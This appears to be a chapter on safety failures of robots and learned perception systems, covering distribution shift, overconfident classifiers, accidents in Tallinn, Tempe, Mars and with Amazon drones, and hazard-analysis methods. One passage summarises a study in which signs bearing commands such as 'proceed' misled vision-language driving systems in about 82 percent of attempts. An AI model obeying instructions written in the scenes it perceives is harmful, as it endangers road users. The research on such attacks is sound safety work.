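Training minimizes the average error over the training images only, so it doesn't directly constrain the output for an unfamiliar scene. The network still produces an output, using whatever patterns happened to work on the training images. Engineers can add an "unknown" label, but then they need examples of unknown things to train it on, and those examples cover only some of what a street may contain.

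D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested how much this leaves to chance in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained sets of networks on the same data, changing only details such as the random numbers used at the start. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test images but differed noticeably on altered ones, so even the designers' data and method did not determine how the networks would handle those images. This is good evidence for premise 2 of the argument for concern, that no specification determines what learned components do in situations it doesn't list.

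Distribution shift, which may have affected crater recognition on IM-2, has an exact definition: the combinations of inputs and correct answers have different probabilities in use from those in the training or test data. It takes several forms:

- **The inputs change.** A red light still means stop, but an illuminated advertisement now shines behind it.
- **The frequencies change.** A robot trained mostly on quiet suburbs moves to a city centre, where buses are much more common.
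- **The correct answer changes.** The same image calls for a different conclusion in a different place. In 2017 a Starship employee told reporters that intersections were the main concern, because cars in many countries may turn right on red and the company's robot could not detect that, as The Guardian Nigeria's *Estonian robots headed for US must master crosswalks* recounts.

More images of the same kind help with the first two but not the third, which requires information about which rule applies at the robot's location.

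### Ninety-nine percent confident and wrong

A classifier normally turns its scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. It raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose a robot's camera records a red pedestrian light with a green advertisement glowing behind it, and the network produces these invented scores:

| Label | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Probability |
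|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 6.0 | 403.4 | 98.9% |
| Don't walk | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.8% |
| Signal off | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2% |

The network wrongly gives "walk" a probability of 99 percent. The formula only compares the scores with one another, so it does not measure whether the image resembles the training data. If the green glow were strong enough to double every score, the probability would rise to 99.99 percent. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved a general version of this in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data*. For a very common type of network, scaling up almost any input far enough pushes the confidence towards 100 percent.

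A classifier is overconfident if it is right less often than its probabilities imply. Engineers can check this by counting how often it was correct when it gave a probability of about 99 percent. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the modern networks they tested were often overconfident even on familiar kinds of image, and that dividing all the scores by one well-chosen number mostly corrected this. Dividing the scores in the table by two would lower the 99 percent to 88.

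However, the correction makes confidence accurate only on average, so it can still be wrong in rare conditions. If a classifier labels 10,000 images with 99 percent confidence and gets 100 wrong, its confidence is right overall. But if 50 of the images have a lit advertisement behind the signal, and 30 of the mistakes are among them, the classifier is right only 40 percent of the time on those images. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) compared several methods of estimating uncertainty in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* and found that the estimates got worse as the test data differed more from the training data.

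Taking more pictures may not help either. If each image had an independent 1 percent chance of error, a robot would misread three in a row once in a million tries. But a robot waiting at a kerb records the same advertisement behind the same signal every time, so if it misreads the first image, it will probably misread the next ones too. Engineers have also built separate detectors for unfamiliar inputs, which are discussed later with other protective systems.

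### Tallinn, 26 October 2026

At about 6 p.m. on a Monday, a delivery robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), which relays a report by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, places the accident at the intersection of Luise and Tehnika streets. According to the city transport company Tallinn Transport, a bus driver and other road users noticed the robot coming. The driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. Up to nine were injured.

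The bus still hit the robot. Its camera recorded the impact, which pushed the robot across the road (Kaper, 2026, *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*). The robot seems to have hurt nobody. A pavement robot is light and slow, so it can probably do little damage in a collision, but people standing in a bus can still be hurt when the bus has to stop for it.

Starship Technologies, which developed and operated the delivery robot, says the robot misread the signal at a pedestrian crossing. The company attributes the error to the lighting at night, an illuminated advertisement, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reports this explanation and draws on ERR News, Estonian World and two other publications.

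The third cause could be the most dangerous, because a robot that mistook crossing traffic's green light for its own would tend to set off when that traffic was moving. A random misreading would sometimes happen when the road was clear. Starship has not confirmed that the robot read the wrong signal, and the company's explanation would also fit a robot that looked at the right signal and got the colour wrong.

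The combination of a particular advertisement with a particular arrangement of signals is a more plausible candidate for a distribution shift than darkness alone. The Monday rush hour fell well after sunset because the clocks had gone back the day before, but this happens every autumn and Starship has worked in the city for years, so darkness cannot have been new to the robots.

A faulty sensor may also have played a part. A Chinese summary of Kaper's article, 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), adds that Pepe Aaviksoo, who runs Starship's operations, said the robot's light sensor had not worked properly and that the company would concentrate on fixing it. This detail is second-hand and translated, so it may be only a loose way of saying that the lights confused the robot. The two explanations call for different repairs, because a broken sensor affects one robot or one batch,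 while a misreading could recur in any robot that meets a similar junction.

The events after the impact are disputed. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026, ERR News) reports that the robot left before the police arrived. "The robot fled, if you can put it that way," a Tallinn Transport official told ERR, according to *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026). The transport company said that leaving the scene of an accident without meeting legal obligations may be an offence.

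Starship denies that the robot fled. According to The Machine Record, the company said that telemetry, the data the robot sends back to it, showed that the robot had been moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. In 凤凰网's version of the company's account, the robot stayed at the scene for about ten minutes, then contacted a support team and got off the road. The two versions differ on where the robot spent the time. Either could be true even if the robot was gone by the time the police came, so the disagreement may be more about the word "fled" than about the facts.

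Andrei Novikov, a member of Tallinn Transport's management board, said the police would have to establish what happened. The Machine Record links no regulator's or court's document to the case. Several things therefore remain open:

- which of Starship's three causes mattered most, and whether the light sensor had a defect;
- why the robot did not stop for the bus, since an explanation of how it misread the signal does not explain that;
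- whether a person at a distance approved the crossing or could have stopped it;
- how many people were hurt, since the reports based on ERR have "up to nine" and Wilkins has "at least nine".

The second point may be the most important, because a robot that checks for approaching vehicles before it enters the road can avoid a collision even if it misreads the signal. Starship's robot either did not detect the bus, predicted its movement wrongly, or detected it but gave the signal priority.

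During its investigation, Starship routed its robots around the junction. This removed one known danger from their operating domain but did not address other junctions with bright advertisements. Aaviksoo said there were many lessons to learn and that "exceptional situations do occur". Starship had called intersections its main concern nine years earlier, so it had considered that an accident could happen at one. Only the company can say whether anyone had considered an advertisement behind a signal and dismissed it.

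### Tempe, 18 March 2018

In an older accident, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) presents the car's internal record almost moment by moment.

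The sensors worked. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was doing about 71 kilometres per hour and was roughly 110 metres away. Braking at 7 metres per second squared after a quarter of a second's delay, it would have needed about 33 metres to stop. The software spent most of the available time changing its label for her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
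|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
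| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. She was crossing outside a marked crosswalk, and the Safety Board found that the design did not account for pedestrians who do that.

The wrong labels alone might not have been fatal, because a car should slow down for anything that moves steadily towards its lane. But each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. With only one position to work from, it treated the object as stationary. This happened repeatedly in the several seconds that Herzberg was walking across the road.

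The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed its response for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay gave the system time to check the danger, or the operator time to take over. When it ended, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the design allowed only a gradual slowdown and a warning sound. The car hit Herzberg at about 63 kilometres per hour. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 metres per second squared, starting a quarter of a second after the software detected the danger, would have cut the impact speed to about 40 kilometres per hour.

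The operator behind the wheel had been looking at a phone until about a second before the impact. The Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17.

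This unanticipated failure was mostly of an ordinary kind. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, and anyone asked would have said a test car might encounter someone doing so. The case therefore gives premise 1 little support. It is better evidence that a system can measure a danger accurately for five seconds without ever representing it as a danger.

Uber changed its software so that an object keeps its movement history when its label changes, removed the one-second pause and left Volvo's emergency braking on. When engineers replayed the sensor data from the crash, the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian about 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The repair worked for this crash, but a replay of a known accident is an easy test. Uber sold its self-driving division to another developer, Aurora, at the end of 2020.

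Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody behind the wheel. Newer perception systems can mark space as occupied without first identifying what occupies it, which removes much of the danger that arises when a system keeps changing its label for an object. But these systems can still misread a scene where the right action depends on a rule, as Waymo's vehicles have done with closed lanes and stopped school buses.

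### Models that turn images and instructions into movements

Uber's system passed information from one module to the next. A vision-language-action model (VLA) combines most of those steps in one network, which takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. In one common design, the model picks each part of a movement, such as how far the gripper goes left or right, from 256 possible values, the way a language model picks its next word.

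The main benefit is that knowledge from the internet carries over to objects the robot has never handled. In *RT-2*, Google DeepMind (2023) reported 62 percent success in unfamiliar situations, against 32 percent for an earlier model without that knowledge. Physical Intelligence (2025), in *π0.5*, sent wheeled robots to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from the training data. As the number of training homes rose to about a hundred, performance in a new home approached that of a model trained in that home. Nearly 98 percent of the examples in the first phase of training came from sources other than these wheeled robots, such as other types of robot and web images.

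Other experiments from 2025 found that high scores can depend on small details of the test. LIBERO is a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, on which leading models succeed more than 90 percent of the time. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered one thing at a time, including the camera angle, the lighting, the background and the arm's starting position. Modest changes to the camera angle or starting position cut some models' success rates from 95 percent to below 30 percent. Rewording the instruction made much less difference. The researchers found that the models tended to disregard the instruction altogether, and had apparently learned which movement went with which scene.

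*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. Models that scored over 90 percent on the standard tasks dropped to zero when the researchers changed the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings in more demanding ways. Some kept making the grasping movement after the researchers had swapped the target for an unrelated object or replaced the instruction with gibberish. The movement looked smooth and normal, whereas a conventional system that could not find the target would have left the target's position blank, which other software could check for.

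These results come from simulations, and the models' final training usually covered a narrow set of tasks, which encourages memorising. The results do not predict how often a well-trained household robot will fail, but they show that a model's success rate in scenes close to its training data is a poor guide to its performance in slightly different ones.

A model that understands written language can also misread a scene by taking words in it as instructions. An older classifier that could not read would be immune to this error. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs with commands such as "proceed" in front of systems built on vision-language models. The attack succeeded in about 82 percent of attempts against a driving system. The researchers designed the signs to deceive, so the figure does not apply to ordinary streets, but those streets are full of writing meant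 for other people that a model could also mistake for instructions.

It is also harder to find out what went wrong when a network goes straight from images to movements, because it may have no labels to record. The Tempe investigators could list every label the software gave Herzberg because one module passed labels to another. Some newer models write out reasons before they act, and *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) reported up to 12 percent better planning in difficult driving situations with a model of this type. The written reasons help an investigator only if they match the action. That match did not come automatically, and NVIDIA used further training to improve it by 37 percent.

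### Does broader training solve the problem?

Developers can reasonably reply that more varied training data should leave fewer unfamiliar scenes, and that a model with more general knowledge should handle the remaining ones better. Starship has an unusual amount of data. Its 2,700 robots together cross roads 100,000 times a day, and the company trains its models on about 200 million crossings, according to estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*.

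The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule, shows how much such data can help. If someone sorts past crossings into types, the chance that the next is a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of crossings. Suppose a million crossings include 200 types seen exactly once. The chance of a new type is then 1 in 5,000, and a fleet of Starship's size would average 20 a day. If 200 million crossings include 2,000 such types, the chance falls to 1 in 100,000, and the fleet would average one a day. Most new types would be harmless, so this is a large gain.

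The estimate assumes that future streets will resemble past ones, but a new advertisement can change a junction overnight. It also assumes that the data describe each scene correctly. If a robot crosses on red and no car comes, nothing draws attention to the mistake. If the training data then use the robot's own reading of the light's colour, the next model will learn the error as correct.

The second half of the reply, that broader training improves the handling of unfamiliar scenes, has mixed support. Fei, Wang and colleagues trained one of their models further on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its overall score rose from 70 to 80, and its success rate with changed camera angles rose from 56 to 93 percent, but its success rate with changed starting positions of the arm stayed at about 30 percent. A developer who looked only at the overall score could have missed that weakness.

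On this evidence, broader training probably makes each crossing safer. The Tallinn accident does not disprove this, since one reported accident among so many crossings is compatible with a very low rate of serious misreadings. But the number of accidents also depends on how many crossings the fleet makes. If better training makes dangerous misreadings ten times rarer while the fleet makes ten times as many crossings, a city will have as many dangerous misreadings as before, and they will come from scenes that even the larger collection of data did not cover.

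## When parts that work as designed combine badly

In an interaction failure, every part meets its specification but the whole still does harm. The accidents in Tallinn and Tempe were different because they involved software that misread a traffic light or mislabelled a person. Suppose a delivery robot is designed to stop for an obstacle and wait until it moves. Each robot would pass an inspection if tested alone, but if two of them meet head-on in the middle of a narrow crossing, both stop and wait, and the crossing stays blocked.

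In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers encountered a problem called bursting in adaptive controllers, which adjust their own model of a machine while running it (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*). While the machine runs smoothly, its measurements hardly vary, so they contain too little information to keep the model accurate. The numbers in the model drift until the machine suddenly begins to oscillate. The oscillation produces varied measurements, the controller corrects its model, and everything looks normal again. Bursting appears only when the controller runs a real machine, so designers could not find it by studying the controller alone.

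According to Premise 1 of the argument for concern, open environments produce situations missing from any list. Interactions between parts also make lists incomplete, and they can arise even when nothing unusual happens outside the machine.

### Counting the combinations

One remedy would be to list every combination of parts in advance and check each one. A system with *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples, and these numbers grow much faster than the system does:

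| Components | Pairs | Triples | Groups of any size from two up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | about 1.1 trillion |

Three events can happen in six orders, so the 1,140 triples for 20 components become 6,840 cases when their order matters. An engineer who spent an hour on each would need 171 forty-hour weeks, or more than three years, and would still not have considered how long each event lasts.

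Most components never affect each other, though, and good designers keep it that way. If they divide 20 components into four groups of five and allow one connection between each pair of groups, they have 46 interactions to check (40 inside the groups and 6 between them) instead of 190. But this counts only the connections the designers intended. Parts also affect each other through vibration, heat, power supplies and shared processor time, which a diagram of data connections does not show.

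### Three accounts of why such accidents happen

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. By "normal" Perrow meant built into the system, not frequent. Two properties together make a system prone to these accidents. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways people did not plan and cannot quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, which means that each event soon triggers the next, with little time to pause or try something else. Perrow sorted technologies and organisations by these properties:

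| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Assembly lines | Dams |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities | Nuclear power stations, space missions |

A lander is both complex and tightly coupled. A pavement robot also interacts in complex ways with the street, but it is less tightly coupled because it can usually stop. Perrow's theory therefore predicts that both machines will behave unexpectedly, but that disasters will come mainly from the lander.

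Perrow also thought that management could not solve the problem. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to work out what is happening, while tightly coupled ones need fast responses set centrally, and an organisation cannot fully provide both. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion. An uncrewed lander has no operators on board, so its designers have to work out in advance what conflicting readings would mean.

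Researchers on high-reliability organisations replied that some organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, had run dangerous, complicated technology for years with very few serious accidents. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, Karl Weick, one of these researchers, found that such organisations put safety first, design and write procedures carefully, keep backups, and train constantly, often in simulators. They avoid Perrow's dilemma by letting people on the spot make decisions while training everyone in the same goals and habits.

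Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats safety as a matter of control in her accident model, STAMP. Perrow's accidents start with several parts failing and their failures interacting, but STAMP also covers accidents in which no part fails. In the model, a controller gives commands, receives feedback and keeps an internal picture of what it controls. The controller may be software, a pilot, a manager or a regulator. An accident happens when the controls do not enforce a safety rule, such as "the engines must keep running until the lander is on the ground". Investigators then ask why the controls failed, instead of tracing a chain of events back to a broken part. Engineers have built a method of hazard analysis on STAMP.

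Leveson, Dulac and Marais argue that Perrow is too pessimistic about what engineers can do, and that the high-reliability researchers confuse reliability with safety.

### Mars Polar Lander: a signal that the software remembered

The main source on Mars Polar Lander is the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by the Special Review Board of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA. The lander's software probably stored a false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded, then cut the engines when it began to use that signal 40 metres above the surface.

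John Casani, who chaired the board, gave Congress more detail in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (2000). The software accepted a contact signal only if it lasted for two readings in a row, but in tests most of the false signals lasted that long. The lander was moving at about 13 metres per second when the engines stopped. It would have fallen for a little over two seconds and probably hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4. The project had saved money by not sending telemetry during the descent, so no flight data confirm this sequence, but the board had little doubt about it.

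Having three legs made a false touchdown more likely, because a signal from any one leg was enough. If each leg had a 70 percent chance of producing a long enough signal, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 percent. Requiring signals from two legs would have lowered this only to 78 percent, since all three unfold in the same way.

Mars Polar Lander comes close to a pure interaction failure but does not clearly qualify, because the software may not have worked as specified. The sensors probably worked. The JPL Special Review Board judged that their electrical design should have performed as expected, although it had no filter against electrical noise. Casani testified that the software was supposed to ignore signals from before the final 40 metres and was "not properly implemented", which would make this an ordinary software fault. But the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's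 reported that the requirement to ignore false signals did not describe those signals. Whether the software met its specification therefore depends on whether "specification" means the general instruction or the detailed description that the programmers needed.

Tests could have exposed the problem. According to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001), neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for checking that brief false signals would be harmless. Engineers also did not repeat the full leg-deployment test after correcting the wiring. The JPL Special Review Board adds that nobody tested the touchdown software with the lander set up as it would fly.

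Mars Polar Lander, cited earlier as an example of an uncommunicated failure, was also partly an example of a dismissed one. After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to look for ways the landing could fail. They identified a premature touchdown signal as one possible cause. The contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, described how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts were satisfied. They dated their final report 1 December, two days before the landing.

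Listing the hazard was not enough, because the experts relied on a description of the software's behaviour that turned out to be wrong. In Leveson's terms, they were controllers with poor feedback. They would have learned more from a test with the real sensors and software.

### Ariane 5: a backup with the same flaw

Ariane 5 is a purer example because both guidance units did what their specification required when a number became too large. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board explains why the software was calculating that number during flight.

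The calculation was part of a routine that lined up the guidance unit with gravity and north before launch. It assumed that the rocket was standing still, so its results were meaningless in flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers kept the routine running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, in case somebody stopped the countdown in its last few seconds. Without this feature, which proved useful once, in 1989, they would have needed 45 minutes or more to line up the unit again.

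Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature. The engineers kept it anyway, presumably because they did not want to change working software. The overflow that shut down both units came about ten seconds before the routine was due to stop.

The backup unit could not take over because it ran the same software and measured the same motion. The designers had planned for random hardware failures, in which one unit breaks and its twin probably still works. Shutting down a unit that reports an error is sensible in that case. But a design error affects both units, and here the rule shut down two units whose hardware was working. A later section works through the arithmetic of such common-cause failures.

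Full-flight simulations could have revealed the problem. The engineers originally planned to include the real guidance units and feed them artificial signals, but in 1992 they decided to use software models of the units instead. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted their technical reasons but thought it risky to assume that earlier tests, or use on Ariane 4, had proved the units suitable for the new rocket.

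ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* advises running software in flight only if the flight needs it. This would have prevented the Ariane 5 accident, and it also leaves fewer combinations to check. The document also recommends that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best available data. That would probably have helped Ariane 5, but Schiaparelli crashed twenty years later because its software calculated a tilt from a gyroscope that kept sending data beyond its measuring range. Whether a sensor should keep sending data therefore depends on what the receiving software does with it.

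### Amazon's drones: another false touchdown

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed four minutes apart at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first had delivered its package and was coming in to land when it cut power to all six propellers at a height of 66 metres. The second did the same at 56 metres. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, attributes the crashes to a combination of rain, faulty lidar readings, a software update and missing contact switches. The evidence is stronger for some of these factors than for others.

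The software update is the best-supported explanation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to RecallCheck's copy of its record, *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. DroneDJ (2025) reports that the NTSB also told the New York Post that the drones had wrongly determined they had touched down.

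The role of rain is doubtful. Bloomberg described a light rain and, citing NTSB documents, reported that the update had made rain more likely to confuse the lidar sensors. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day, and a final report normally carries more weight than earlier documents. The faulty lidar readings also come from Bloomberg's account, but they are consistent with the wrong altitude that the NTSB found and do not depend on rain.

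The claim about the switches comes from three people who spoke to Bloomberg. The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that were pushed in when it touched the ground; the MK30 has none. One of the three said that the MK27 registered a landing only if at least two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two prongs, agreed. In mid-air both prongs would have been out, so a wrong lidar reading would not have been enough to register a landing.

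Amazon called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented the accident. It also said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. The company is right that switches can fail too, but under the reported voting rule, at least one switch would have had to fail at the same time as the lidar. If Bloomberg's sources described the rule correctly, the old design would probably have kept these two drones in the air.

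Removing the switches may still have been reasonable, because Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, while the MK30 drops packages from about four metres up. One engineer could defend removing the switches, and another the software update, without either noticing that the removal had made the update more dangerous.

But the altitude reading was already wrong, so this was not purely an interaction failure. The missing switches may have turned that error into a crash. The crashes are also weak evidence that serious failures first appear in use, because Amazon was testing the update at its own range and nobody was hurt. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved changes to the drones' altitude sensing in March 2025, and Amazon says a single wrong lidar reading can no longer cause an accident.

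### What evidence could separate the three accounts

The three accounts lead to different advice. Perrow wanted society to abandon nuclear power because its worst accidents would be catastrophic. The high-reliability researchers would improve the organisation, and Leveson would redesign the controls.

A long record without accidents does little to decide between Perrow and the high-reliability school. An organisation with a 2 percent chance of a major accident each year has about a 55 percent chance (0.98³⁰) of going 30 years without one. A major accident does not settle the question either, because defenders of the high-reliability view can say that the organisation had stopped behaving like a reliable one.

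Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile Perrow's theory with high-reliability theory. On this view, an organisation starts out careful, but its people gradually depart from written procedures because the shortcuts seem to work. Then an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely again, and they can't. High-reliability theory describes how organisations resist this decline, and Perrow's theory describes what happens once it has gone too far. This account is plausible, but it makes both theories harder to test, since almost any accident will fit one stage or the other.

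Comparing several companies that fly the same model of drone in similar places, but with very different training and management, would be more informative. Similar accident rates would favour Perrow, while large and lasting differences would favour the high-reliability school. To test Leveson's model, analysts would have to name the missing control before an accident, because afterwards somebody can nearly always find one.

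The two space accidents already provide a little evidence. Mars Polar Lander fits the high-reliability view. The project had to land on Mars for about half the cost of an earlier mission, many of its developers worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a single person often covered an important technical area. The JPL Special Review Board blamed these conditions for a breakdown in communication between groups. Ariane 5 is harder to explain this way, because the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board praised the general quality of the programme's engineering. However, the accident happened on the rocket's first flight, and the high-reliability researchers mostly studied organisations that repeat the same operations every day.

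Both accidents fit Leveson's model well, but this is limited support because they were among the spacecraft losses she studied, and a model should fit the accidents its author had in mind. Its practical advice is still useful. Perrow's theory gives an engineer little to do about a leg sensor except simplify the lander, while Leveson's model leads the engineer to ask what could make the software wrongly register a landing.

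### When the parts are whole robots

A fleet is also a system whose parts can combine badly. Its machines usually run the same software version, so a flaw in one is normally a flaw in all of them. The second MK30 to crash was a separate aircraft but had the same flaw as the first, just as Ariane 5's backup unit had the same flaw as its primary unit.

Copies of a machine can also repeat a mistake before anyone has time to react. In October 2025, an MK30 drone hit a crane in Tolleson, Arizona, and a second one hit the same crane while its operator was looking into the first collision. FLYING reports that the first drone's planned altitude was about 60 metres and that the crane could reach about 90. An association of aircraft owners and pilots took the crashes as a sign of a systemic problem. They may only show that neither drone detected the crane or had a warning about it, but the second drone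 was still heading for an obstacle that the first had already hit, which is a fault in how the fleet shares information.

Several small drones lost control and fell during a light show in Orlando, Florida, in December 2024, and one seriously injured a child, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*.

Robots in a fleet also react to one another, or to the same message at the same time. On Monday 31 August 2026, delivery robots from the company Coco blocked a pavement in Chicago, and a runner filmed them (the date is from ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). Coco blamed a "sidewalk deployment error" that made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station, in a statement printed in full in ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). The company said its staff cleared the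 robots within minutes, fixed the routing behaviour and added safeguards.

The statement does not explain what the error was or why the robots changed route, so it is unclear whether each robot followed its specification. A group of robots could cause a jam even if each one did. Suppose ten robots leave a station one minute apart, and a narrow stretch of pavement lets one through every 30 seconds, so normally no queue forms. Then all ten are notified at once that their usual street is closed, and each correctly calculates that the narrow stretch is the shortest way round. If they all arrive together, the last robot waits four and a half minutes, and people on foot have to get past the queue. If each robot then treats the queue as an obstacle and looks for another route, they may all turn round together and jam the next street.

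A test with one robot would not reveal the problem in this example, because the route is good until the others take it too. Checking every pair of robots is also impractical. Starship's 2,700 robots form about 3.6 million pairs. The robots in most pairs never meet, but they may still depend on the same maps, servers and software.

Fleet designers can make robots less likely to all react the same way at once. A central planner can send robots along different routes, or each robot can wait for a random time before it changes course. If ten robots chose independently and at random between two equally good routes, the chance that all ten would pick the same one would be 1 in 512. But a central planner with a wrong map can misdirect every robot at once, and a robot that waits needs somewhere safe to do so. Robots that stop together may also request help at the same time, which can overload the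 people who supervise them.

The jam in Chicago did little harm, and pavement robots can queue safely. The same behaviour would be more dangerous in drones, which use up their batteries while they wait, or in robotaxis that block a street an ambulance needs.

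## Searching for hazards before operation

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a machine could cause harm, carried out before the machine enters service. The German car industry's association, VDA (2025), describes several of the many methods in its guide to risk analysis. Three of them differ mainly in whether the search begins with the parts, the harm or the commands. They can be compared by applying each to the task that went wrong in Tallinn, where a delivery robot had to cross a road with traffic lights.

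### Starting from the parts

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst divides the robot into parts and writes down what each one is for. For each part, the analyst then asks how it could fail, why, and what would happen next. Many teams also score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. With invented scores from 1 to 5, part of the table might look like this:

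| Part | How it can fail | Effect | Severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel motor | Stops turning | Robot stands still in the road | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 |
| Camera | Dirt covers the lens | Robot cannot see the light, so it waits | 1 × 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Signal-reading software | Reports green when the light is red | Robot drives in front of traffic | 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 |

The dirty lens harms nobody, yet it gets a higher total than the dead motor. Multiplying the scores can rank a frequent minor fault above a rare dangerous one.

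Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) covers parts thoroughly because the analyst can work down a list of them. But it considers one failure at a time, so it can easily miss accidents that require several failures at once or that happen when no part has failed.

### Starting from the harm

Fault tree analysis works backwards from a harmful event. Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, according to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. The analyst asks what could cause the event, then asks the same about each cause, and stops at events simple enough to estimate. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough. Under an AND gate, all of them must occur together. Here is a small tree with invented probabilities for each crossing:

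- Robot drives into the path of a vehicle (AND): 1.2 in 100 million
  - Robot enters on red (OR): 12 in 100,000
    - Software gets the colour wrong: 10 in 100,000
    - Software reads a signal meant for other traffic: 2 in 100,000
  - A vehicle is approaching: 1 in 10
  - Robot fails to detect the vehicle: 1 in 1,000

An OR gate very nearly adds small probabilities, and an AND gate multiplies them if the events are independent. A fleet that crosses roads 100,000 times a day, as Starship's does, would have one such event in a little over two years.

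However, these events are not independent. If the software has read the green light meant for crossing traffic, a vehicle is almost certainly approaching. Changing the probability of an approaching vehicle from 1 in 10 to 1 for that branch raises the total to 3 in 100 million, or about one event every eleven months, and makes the rarer of the two misreadings the larger source of danger.

In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) raise the more basic objection that software does not fail at random the way worn parts do. The chance of misreading a signal's colour might be almost zero at most junctions but close to one where there is a green advertisement behind the signal, and an average over all junctions would hide that difference.

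### Starting from control

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is based on Leveson's accident model, which treats accidents as failures of control. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** The analysts choose which losses to prevent, such as injuries, and which hazards could lead to them. One hazard is that the robot is in the path of a vehicle that cannot stop gently. Reversing it gives a constraint: the robot must not enter the road unless every approaching vehicle can stop gently.
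2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what gives commands, and what information comes back. The robot's planning software commands the wheels and receives data from the cameras. In many fleets, a remote assistant can also approve or stop a crossing.
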